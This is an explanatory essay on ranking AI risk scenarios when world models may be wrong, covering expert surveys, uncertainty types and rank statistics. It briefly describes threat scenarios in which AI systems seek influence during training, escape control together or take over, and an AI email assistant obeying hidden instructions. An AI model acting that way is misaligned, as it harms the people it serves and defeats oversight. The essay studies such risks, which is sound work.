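# Ranking AI risk scenarios when the underlying model may be wrong

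## What a scenario ranking is and what can be uncertain in it

A risk scenario for artificial intelligence (AI) is an account of how AI leads, step by step, to serious harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe one in which a developer releases an AI model that can write very convincing phishing emails. Criminals adapt the model, existing defences do not recognise the new attack, the attackers get into critical infrastructure, and the power grid fails. Ranking scenarios means putting them in order, usually by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Governments and AI developers do this to decide what to prepare for.

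People rank risks because money, staff and attention are limited. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) worked from a catalogue of 1,725 documented AI risks, most of which fit into 24 groups. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tells organisations in its risk framework to triage because resources are finite, and ISO 31000, an international standard that recommends ordering risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Capacity for analysis is also limited. Touzet and colleagues note that a team that has laid out many scenarios must choose which ones to quantify first, and it looks for those that probably add most to the total risk.

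Official bodies already work this way. The UK government keeps an AI risk register that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Jarvis (2026). An EU code of practice has AI developers build risk scenarios and then estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they find, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern "predict-then-act", in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact, then prepares for the highest expected harm.

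### Likelihood times severity

The usual score is likelihood multiplied by severity. A scenario with a 2% chance of killing one million people scores 20,000 expected deaths. One with a 20% chance of killing 50,000 people scores 10,000 and ranks lower, although it is ten times as likely. If two scenarios are equally severe, their order depends on likelihood alone.

Few analysts have numbers that exact, so many use bands. The matrix in the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* has five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five impact bands, from minor to catastrophic. The percentage is the chance that a reasonable worst case, such as a severe drought or storm, happens at least once in the assessment period, so it doesn't cover milder versions of the same event. One likelihood band runs from 5% to 25%, so two risks in the same square can differ almost fivefold in likelihood.

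Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 experts to spread their probability over five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and used the mean level as the score. An expert who gave 50% to level 3, 30% to level 4 and 20% to level 5 would produce a mean of 3.7. This score combines likelihood and severity, but it is not expected harm, because it treats the steps between levels as equal in size. On the scale, "substantial" harm meant at most 99 casualties, while "severe" harm went up to a million deaths.

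Whatever the scale, the likelihoods come from a world model, a set of assumptions about how AI and society will develop. An analyst who gives a scenario a 3% likelihood has assumed something about how fast AI improves, how reliably AI systems do what people want, and how governments react. The baseline model is the world model that the analyst takes for granted while ranking. Saeri and colleagues wrote down part of theirs as a "business as usual" case, in which organisations and governments carry on with existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks.

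### Four kinds of uncertainty

Phishing is a convenient example for separating the ways a probability can be uncertain, because the arithmetic is short. Suppose criminals use an AI phishing tool to send fifty emails to a particular company, and an analyst wants the probability that they break in.

The first kind of uncertainty is chance within a model. The analyst knows that each email succeeds with probability 2% and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of the 50 emails succeeds is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. She knows every probability in the model but still cannot say whether this company will suffer a breach. Economists often reserve the word "risk" for this kind of uncertainty, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

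Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers inside a model whose structure the analyst accepts. The success rate might be 1%, which lowers the probability of a breach to about 39%, or 4%, which raises it to 87%. Touzet and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to replace the single rate with a probability distribution and run thousands of simulated trials, each with a rate drawn from it. This produces a range of outcomes with their frequencies. More data reduces uncertainty about the rate, since the analyst can estimate it better with more emails on record.

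Structural uncertainty concerns which variables and causal links belong in the model. The formula above assumes that attempts are independent, but Touzet and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt, using the failure of the first hundred attempts to design the next one. A model without that link underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. A larger sample of early emails would give a more precise estimate of the early success rate but would not correct this error. The same kind of uncertainty arises at the scale of whole economies, over whether AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Adjusting the growth rate in a model that omits this feedback loop is a poor substitute for including it.

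Misspecification means that none of the models under consideration is right. Suppose the analyst divides her confidence between two models, one in which attempts are independent and one in which attackers learn. Both assume that a human employee opens the email. If the company has handed its inbox to an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a message, neither model includes the attackers' way in, and the analyst can't fix this by dividing her confidence differently.

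In both of these last two kinds of uncertainty, the analyst doubts the structure of her model. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes them by what the decision maker is willing to commit to. If she is unsure which of a set of probability distributions is right but maintains that one of them is, her uncertainty is usually called ambiguity, and she expects that enough evidence would show the set to be adequate. Under misspecification, she uses the set because it is the best she has, and she allows that her beliefs might never settle inside it, whatever she learns. Theorists in this tradition often draw no sharp line between parameter and structural uncertainty, because they can treat each value of an unknown parameter as one more distribution in the set. The line is still useful for ranking AI scenarios, because a wrong number and a missing causal link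 need different corrections.

Every model is misspecified under this definition because every model simplifies, as *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. But the paper also quotes the statistician George Box, who thought it wrong "to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". For a ranking, an omission is a serious concern if correcting it would change some probability enough to change the order.

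*Don't know, can't know* (2011) describes three levels of uncertainty within a model (events, parameters and the choice of model) and two outside it (inadequacies that analysts acknowledge and those they do not know about). British pandemic planning suffered from an omission outside the model. Mengesha and colleagues recall that an influenza pandemic topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate the spread by people without symptoms that defined COVID-19.

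There is some evidence that people react to these kinds of uncertainty differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues offered 125 students in Italy bets on the colour of a card, with a €20 prize. In one version, the deck held either 25% or 75% black cards, each with a known 50% chance. In the second, the same two decks were possible but the students weren't told the chances. In the third, the deck might also have a composition that wasn't listed. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid not knowing the chances, and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility of an unlisted deck. Follow-up experiments, including one with risk professionals, supported the distinction. These experiments suggest that people care about the distinction, but they can't show that anyone should give up money to avoid either kind of uncertainty.

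### Deep uncertainty

In AI forecasting several of these doubts usually arrive together, and the people involved disagree about them. The standard term for that state comes from long-term policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision dispute, one or more of the following:

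- which conceptual models correctly relate the main forces that will shape the long-term future;
- which probability distributions to use for the key variables and parameters in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Knight (1921) made a simpler distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not. He thought uncertainty arises mostly because a situation is so nearly unique that nobody can collect a group of similar ones.

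All three parts of the 2003 definition apply to AI. Analysts disagree about models, for instance about whether progress will stay gradual or become self-reinforcing. They also disagree about probabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. The disagreement about values is easier to miss because a severity scale can hide it. Saeri and colleagues needed one scale for very different harms, so "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths and also the collapse of democracy worldwide or an authoritarian regime that nobody can remove. They concede that these harms might not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. No forecast will settle that question, because two people could agree on every probability and still rank the scenarios differently if they value freedom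 differently.

The definition also covers disagreement between people who have no doubts. If one ministry is certain that AI will develop slowly and another is certain that it will not, the government that has to act on their advice still faces deep uncertainty. The definition now used at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, given in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), has the same three parts with small changes. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, broadens the term to include incomplete information about which actions are available now or will be later. Lempert and colleagues proposed their definition together with a method, Robust Decision Making, which looks for actions that perform reasonably well across many possible futures.

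### An example with two world models

A small invented example makes it possible to follow these distinctions in numbers. None of its figures is an estimate of anything. It has three risk scenarios, all equally severe:

- A: people misuse AI in war or in a mass attack.
- B: people lose control of misaligned AI, that is, of AI systems with goals that conflict with what their makers intended.
- C: a small group uses AI to concentrate power in its own hands.

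The scenarios resemble the threat classes that Mengesha and colleagues use, which are power concentration, loss of control, and AI combined with biology or cyberattacks.

There are also two world models. Under M1, AI progresses gradually and the systems are mostly obedient. Under M2, progress is rapid and control over the systems is weak. The letter p stands for the probability that M1 is right, which leaves 1 − p for M2. Each world model gives every scenario a probability over the same fixed period:

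| World model | A (misuse) | B (loss of control) | C (concentration of power) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: gradual progress, mostly obedient systems | 4% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| M2: rapid progress, weak control | 3% | 20% | 2% | 25% |

Scenarios and world models are different things, though they are easily confused. Loss of control is possible under both M1 and M2, but its probability differs between them. Mengesha and colleagues found the same overlap when they compared their scenarios with five UK government pictures of the world in 2030, including "Slow Burn" and "Take-off". Each of their scenarios fitted at least two of the five.

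The example in the table can illustrate all four kinds of uncertainty. If M2 is right and its figures are exact, B still has only a 20% probability, so whether it happens is a matter of chance. Someone who accepts M2 but thinks the 20% should be 15% doubts a parameter. Uncertainty about whether M1 or M2 is right is structural, and p expresses it. If AI develops in a way that neither model describes, the example is misspecified, and p does not account for that possibility.

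Suppose a planner can take one of three actions. Action a halves the probability of A, action b halves the probability of B, and action r cuts the probability of every scenario by a fifth. Decision theorists set out such a choice as a grid, with the actions in the rows and the possible states of the world in the columns. Helgeson points out that before the grid can be drawn, someone must have thought of the actions worth considering and divided up all the ways the relevant events could turn out. Here each cell gives the risk left after the action, measured as the sum of the three scenarios' probabilities.

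| Action | Risk left under M1 | Risk left under M2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8% | 25% |
| a: halves A | 6% | 23.5% |
| b: halves B | 7.5% | 15% |
| r: cuts every scenario by a fifth | 6.4% | 20% |

Adding the probabilities gives the exact chance of at least one disaster only if no two scenarios can happen together. If the scenarios were independent, the chance without any action would be 7.8% under M1 and 24.0% under M2, so the sum overstates it slightly under M1 and by about one percentage point under M2. The sum can also be read as expected harm, with one scenario's damage as the unit. It is then exact even when scenarios overlap, provided that the damage from two of them adds up.

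The figure for b under M2 is the sum of 3% for A, 10% for B (half of the original 20%) and 2% for C, which is 15%. The figure for r is the whole original sum multiplied by 0.8, so 8% becomes 6.4% and 25% becomes 20%.

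## How experts have ranked AI risks, and how firm the order is

Existing rankings of AI risks mostly come from asking experts, because the worst outcomes have no track record from which to calculate a frequency. The ranking that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 is worth examining closely because they gave intervals for their estimates and asked about severity under two policy scenarios.

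### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. Their 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. The first round ran in September 2025. In October and November the participants saw charts of the previous round's ratings and other participants' written reasons, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

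For each risk, participants assigned probabilities to the five severity levels, looking ahead to late 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Participants rated only risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

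The top level, "catastrophic", had a threshold for each of ten types of harm, including a million deaths for physical harm and $100 billion for financial losses. If a risk could cause several types of harm, participants had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. A 21% probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks therefore includes events such as a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody, so it is not a 21% chance of a million deaths.

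These were the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
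| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

The two measures in the table give different orders. The top three risks tie on mean severity, and only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Competitive dynamics drops to fourth of the five when they are ranked by probability of catastrophe. Misalignment is not in the table, but its probability of catastrophe was about 17%, well above the figure for false information. A planner who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes would put misalignment ahead of false information, while one who goes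 by mean severity would do the opposite. False information has a high mean because the panel gave a lot of weight to the middle of the scale, where harms are serious but not catastrophic.

### What the intervals measure

Saeri and colleagues calculated the 95% intervals by bootstrapping. This usually means drawing a new panel at random from the actual one, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the mean, thousands of times over. The spread of these means estimates the sampling error, which is how much the mean would vary if the researchers recruited other panels of the same kind. A larger panel reduces this error.

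The interval for the mean is much narrower than the range of opinion. For dangerous capabilities, it is 9.5 percentage points wide. If all 120 experts in that field answered, this width implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 27 points, which is more than the mean. Some experts probably put the chance of catastrophe above one half. This fits Saeri and colleagues' finding that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

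Sampling error also leaves out mistakes that the whole panel shares. Suppose 100 analysts all accept M1, the world model of gradual progress from the earlier example. Their estimates for loss of control average 1%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the 95% interval for their mean runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. If M2 is the right model, the true figure is 20%. Surveying 10,000 such analysts would narrow the interval to between 0.98% and 1.02% without correcting the error.

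The written comments on misalignment show that the real panel did not share a single world model. One expert expected frontier AI models to complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks without help by 2030, and thought this would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others thought that AI systems have no goals of their own and that any harm comes from the human values built into them. The business-as-usual description could not settle this disagreement, because it covers what organisations and governments do but not how quickly AI improves. The panel's mean weights each world model by how many participants held it, which depended partly on recruitment. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about their own field. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North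 America.

Under the Delphi method, participants had read each other's reasons from the second round on, so their final answers were not independent. A different panel would have written different comments, and its answers might have shifted in a different direction. Resampling individuals from the final round does not capture this, so the published intervals may be too narrow even as measures of sampling error.

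### Testing whether two ranks differ

Even if sampling error were the only problem, it would still be unclear how much of the order to believe. A common way to judge whether two estimates differ is to check whether their intervals overlap. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that a formal test would find a significant difference if two 95% intervals do not overlap, but that the difference may still be significant if they do.

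For example, the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%. But for both true values to lie in that overlap, the first estimate would have to be too high and the second too low, which is less likely than either error alone. The comparison should instead use the difference between the estimates, which is 8.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 15 points. That interval excludes zero, so a test of this pair alone would rank dangerous capabilities higher.

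A rank depends on many such comparisons, however, and each one is another chance to be wrong. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a method that takes this into account. Its result is a confidence set for a rank, meaning a set of positions that contains the true one with at least 95% probability in large samples. One of their examples uses five areas of the United States and a measure of how well children there move up the income ladder:

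| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Confidence set for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

To find the set for Trenton, the analyst calculates the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas. She then puts an interval around each difference, wide enough that all four intervals are right at once with 95% probability. The interval for Trenton minus Linton lies entirely below zero, so Linton must rank higher. Albany must rank lower, because the interval for Trenton minus Albany lies entirely above zero. The other two intervals contain zero, so they don't show which area ranks higher. With one area above Trenton and one below, Trenton's rank is 2, 3 or 4.

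If N⁻ of the p items are reliably higher than a given item and N⁺ are reliably lower, its rank lies between N⁻ + 1 and p − N⁺. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for the calculation. The interval for each difference between two items is the estimated difference plus or minus c standard errors. The squared standard error is the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance, which allows for errors that tend to move together. The program simulates the largest of the standardised errors and sets c to the value it stays below 95% of the time. A claim about the whole ranking involves every pair of items, so c has to be larger than for a claim about one item's rank.

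An analyst can apply this method roughly to the five probabilities of catastrophe in the Delphi study, again treating the errors as independent. Ranking dangerous capabilities among the five takes four comparisons, for which a cautious value of c is 2.5 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for its lead over false information then runs from about 0.3 to 17 points, and the other three differences are far from significant, so its rank is somewhere from 1 to 4. Ranking all five risks together takes ten comparisons, which raises c to about 2.8. The interval for the largest difference in the table then includes zero, so each risk could hold any of the five places.

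More pairs of risks might be distinguishable if experts who are pessimistic about one risk tend to be pessimistic about others, because the errors would then partly cancel in the differences. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can do the full calculation. The top of the list is the hardest part to order. Six of the 24 risks each had less than a 10% probability of catastrophe, at least 11.5 percentage points below dangerous capabilities, and a gap of that size would probably hold up under the stricter test.

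Mogstad and colleagues show that bootstrapping the ranks directly fails when more than two items are close together. This method resamples the data, ranks the items again each time, and reports the range of positions that comes up most often. If many items are tied, the chance that this range contains the true rank falls towards zero as their number grows. This is a serious problem here because the top three scores on the list are identical to two decimal places.

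Their own results show that how firm a ranking is depends on the data. In an international comparison of school systems, only a few countries could be among the top or bottom three. The order of the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States was also fairly firm, but rankings of all the zones, or of smaller units such as counties, were much less informative. One experiment near Seattle helped poor families move to districts whose estimated mobility was in the top third for the county. According to Mogstad and colleagues, a district could have been in that group through statistical noise alone.

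### How the order changes with the question

With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. These falls differ by up to 0.17 points, more than three times the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked risks under business as usual, so the order at the top could easily change.

With mitigations, the probability of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to about 7% for competitive dynamics and from 18.0% to 11% for power centralisation, widening the gap between them from 1.4 points to about 4. The probability was 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment. Neither had been among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but both now had a higher probability of catastrophe than competitive dynamics, which had tied for first on mean severity. The figure for environmental harm should carry less weight than the others because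 it comes from the smallest group of raters.

Each ranking holds only if its assumption about policy is true. The second is more useful to a government that expects to act on AI, and the first to one that wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. But the second is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations very short. They worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. They acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies. One could have assumed tighter rules on releasing AI models, and another little more than voluntary testing.

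A large fall may mean that a risk is easy to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues also suggest that work on it might already be under way, or that the estimate had further to fall because it started higher. Their data cannot separate these three explanations. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study ranks dangers but not opportunities to reduce them. In terms of the earlier example, it provides estimates for the row with no action and for one row representing an unspecified bundle of actions. A planner choosing between action a and action b needs to know what each does on its own. A severe risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap remedy, though such a risk might also be a reason to stop whatever creates it.

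The participants also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and this time all 272 saw all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Disinformation and influence campaigns came third, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice certain risks more when they are outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale misses. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, since a gradual loss of skill and independence is hard to express as deaths or dollars.

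The scale also affects the order. In a pilot test, the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own. The researchers say small changes to such thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also say some people may find it easier to picture a catastrophe from a security threat than from slow social change.

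The order also depends on how the categories are drawn. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both state programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals with commercial AI tools. If it were split in two, each part would be no more probable than the whole, and probably less, so both might rank lower even though the danger had not changed. Other categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. In Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the study's co-author Peter Slattery calls competitive dynamics an instrumental risk, one that creates others. If a race between companies leads to the release of an AI model that terrorists then misuse, the same deaths could count under two or three headings.

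For this reason, the researchers advise against combining the figures into one, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, so that one event set off all of them, the chance would be no more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Where the true chance falls in that range depends on what the risks have in common. Fast progress in AI is an obvious candidate because it could raise many of them together.

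### Risk matrices and coarse scores

Most organisations have no panel of 272 experts, and many use a risk matrix instead, like the UK Cabinet Office's. Cox (2008) observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices were popular in fields from counterterrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions. His best-known objection, which the risk practitioner Talbot (2018) repeats, is that a matrix can reliably compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

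A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. For example, one risk might have a 24% chance of killing 900,000 people, and another a 6% chance of killing 1.1 million. Both fall in the Cabinet Office's 5% to 25% likelihood band, but on the Delphi study's severity scale the first is "severe" and the second "catastrophic". A matrix built from these two scales would therefore rank the second risk higher, even though the first has 216,000 expected deaths, more than three times the second's 66,000.

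Defenders of the matrix can reply that coarse scores still sort extreme cases, because a risk in a higher band than another for both likelihood and impact has higher expected harm whatever the exact numbers are. Talbot adds that matrices help people set priorities somewhat more consistently and draw decision-makers' attention to the most important risks. He also thinks the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating.

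The strength of this reply depends on where the risks lie. If they are spread evenly over a five-by-five grid, there is a 32% chance that one of two randomly chosen risks is higher than the other on both counts. For the other 68% of pairs, the order depends on exact values, which the bands don't give. AI risks are probably harder to order than evenly spread ones. Privacy violations and fraud already happen every day and each usually does limited damage, whereas the gravest outcomes seem much less likely. When risks lie along this diagonal, from frequent and mild to rare and severe, none is higher than another on both counts. In that case, a matrix is useful for discarding risks that are both unlikely and minor, but it can't order the rest.

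*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This removes errors from rounding, but it would not have helped the 100 analysts who all accepted M1, because their numbers were already exact and the error was in the model that produced them.

### An earlier survey that took the catastrophe as given

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and to some independent researchers. They received 75 replies and published the main results in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% among the possible causes.

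The survey named five scenarios and included an option for anything else. In the first, a single hostile AI system quickly became powerful enough to take over the world. In the second, many AI systems learned to seek influence during training and later escaped control together. In the third, AI systems pursued easily measured goals instead of the ones people care about, until humanity permanently lost some of its influence over the future. The fourth was a war made worse by AI, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

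The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Medians need not add up to 100%. The means do, apart from rounding, and were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for the rest. Few of the researchers thought the five named scenarios were about equally likely. The medians were close because respondents held strong but differing opinions. Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

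Respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for the kind of certainty people have about a fair die. Many also thought the available set of scenarios was incomplete. "Other scenarios" had the highest median of any category, so a ranking of only the five named scenarios would leave out the top one. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

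The definition of an AI catastrophe was also unclear. It included any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing or using AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to cover a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI system would have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. They also acknowledged that the scenarios might have overlapped, which makes it harder to divide 100% among them.

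Because the question took the catastrophe as given, the answers don't show how likely respondents thought one was. A researcher who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 50% could give identical answers. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since they entered the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that these people did not necessarily find that scenario less plausible than before. They may have come to think that one of the other catastrophes would happen first.

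## Why a conditional ranking can mislead

The answers to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey form a conditional ranking, an order of scenarios that holds only if some condition is true. Most rankings of AI risks are conditional, and analysts do not always state the condition.

A ranking may be conditional on a baseline model being true. In the running example, an analyst who accepts M1 (gradual progress, mostly obedient systems) ranks misuse (A) first, concentration of power (C) second and loss of control (B) last. A ranking may also be conditional on a catastrophe having occurred, as in the survey, or on a policy being in force, such as "business as usual" in the Delphi study. A single ranking can depend on all three conditions.

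### From conditional to unconditional probability

The unconditional probability of a scenario is its average over all world models, each weighted by its own probability. For a scenario S and world models M1 to Mn, of which at most one is right:

P(S) = P(M1) × P(S | M1) + … + P(Mn) × P(S | Mn) + P(O) × P(S | O)

P(S | M1) is the probability of S if M1 is right, and O ("other") is the possibility that the right model is one nobody has written down. An analyst who ranks scenarios using only the baseline model keeps the first term and drops the rest, which in effect sets P(M1) to 1.

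Suppose for now that P(O) is zero, so that M1 has probability p and M2 (rapid progress, weak control) has the rest. In percentage points:

- A: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p
- B: p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 19p
- C: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

B ranks above C when 20 − 19p is greater than 2 + p, which is when p is below 0.90. B ranks above A when p is below 0.85.

| p | A (misuse) | B (loss of control) | C (concentration of power) | Order |
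|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.00% | A, C, B |
| 0.95 | 3.95% | 1.95% | 2.95% | A, C, B |
| 0.87 | 3.87% | 3.47% | 2.87% | A, B, C |
| 0.80 | 3.80% | 4.80% | 2.80% | B, A, C |

At p = 0.8, the planner still thinks the baseline is four times as likely as its rival, yet loss of control has moved from last place to first. Ranking the scenarios using only the most probable world model would therefore give the wrong order.

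The size of the gaps explains why. M1 puts A three points above B, while M2 puts B 17 points above A. B therefore ranks higher overall whenever 17 × (1 − p) is greater than 3 × p, which is true when p is below 0.85. An improbable model can reverse an order if the gap it implies is much larger than the baseline's. Choosing p is hard, but here a planner only needs to know whether it is above or below 0.85.

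With the same numbers, a person can easily go wrong when a question assumes that a catastrophe has happened. Suppose that exactly one of the three disasters has happened, and that a respondent started with p = 0.8. Under M1 the shares are 50% for A, 37.5% for C and 12.5% for B. Under M2 they are 12%, 8% and 80%. If the respondent averages these with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A gets 42%, C 32% and B 26%, the same order as in the baseline. But a disaster is about three times as likely under M2, so a respondent who supposes that one has happened should raise the probability of M2 from 20% to 44%. With these weights B gets 42%, A 33% and C 25%, which matches the unconditional order. It is unclear how many of the survey's 75 respondents made that adjustment.

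Unlike the other conditions, a condition about policy can be made true by people's choices. If the planner at p = 0.8 takes action b, which halves the probability of loss of control, B falls to 2.4% and the order is again A, C, B. An official who saw only this ranking might conclude that loss of control deserved the least money and cut the programme that had put it last. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that when choosing a safety strategy, the probability of disaster given each strategy may be more relevant than the unconditional probability. The unconditional probability already includes a guess about which strategy people will choose.

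### When the omission is harmless

Leaving out a rival model does not always change the ranking. Suppose a different rival to M1 doubled the probability of every scenario, giving A 8%, C 6% and B 2%. The order would then be A, C, B at every value of p. More generally, if the rival multiplies every scenario's probability by the same factor k, each scenario's unconditional probability is its baseline probability times p + k(1 − p). Because this multiplier is the same for every scenario, it changes the total but not the order. The total still matters to a government deciding how much to spend on AI risks overall.

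The order of two scenarios also holds if it is the same under every model, even when the factors differ. Misuse (A) is one point above concentration of power (C) under both M1 and M2, so A stays above C whatever p is.

Some corrections to a baseline may affect all scenarios about equally. For example, if M1 underestimated how many organisations would use AI, fixing this might raise the estimates for all three scenarios by similar factors. But correcting for weaker control over AI systems would affect one scenario far more than the others.

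Sometimes a planner needs a conditional ranking. Suppose officials are drafting a treaty on AI that will take ten years to come into force. If progress is rapid, the treaty will arrive too late to affect anything, so the expected benefit of each draft is p times its benefit under M1. Because p is the same for every draft, it doesn't affect their ranking. The officials should therefore use M1's figures to decide what the treaty covers, even if they think M2 is more likely. They need p only when they compare the treaty with something that would also help under M2, such as better methods for shutting down a misbehaving system.

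The same reasoning can apply to a condition that everyone hopes is false. Cappelen and colleagues ask what people should do if humanity is going to lose to AI whatever happens, and answer that they should try to delay it. Conditional rankings also let people who disagree about p work out together what follows from M1 without first settling whether M1 is right.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

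An analyst may doubt the baseline without having any rival to put beside it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this case for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. They point out that an expert who calculates a probability has really given the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. For a catastrophe X, the full probability is:

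P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

This is the earlier formula with a single model and an "other" term. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives an "other" term of one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

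Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could just as well mean that the true probability is lower. But when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, the correction matters little for moderate probabilities. An error term that doubles an estimate of 0.001% would raise an estimate of 10% only to about 10.001%.

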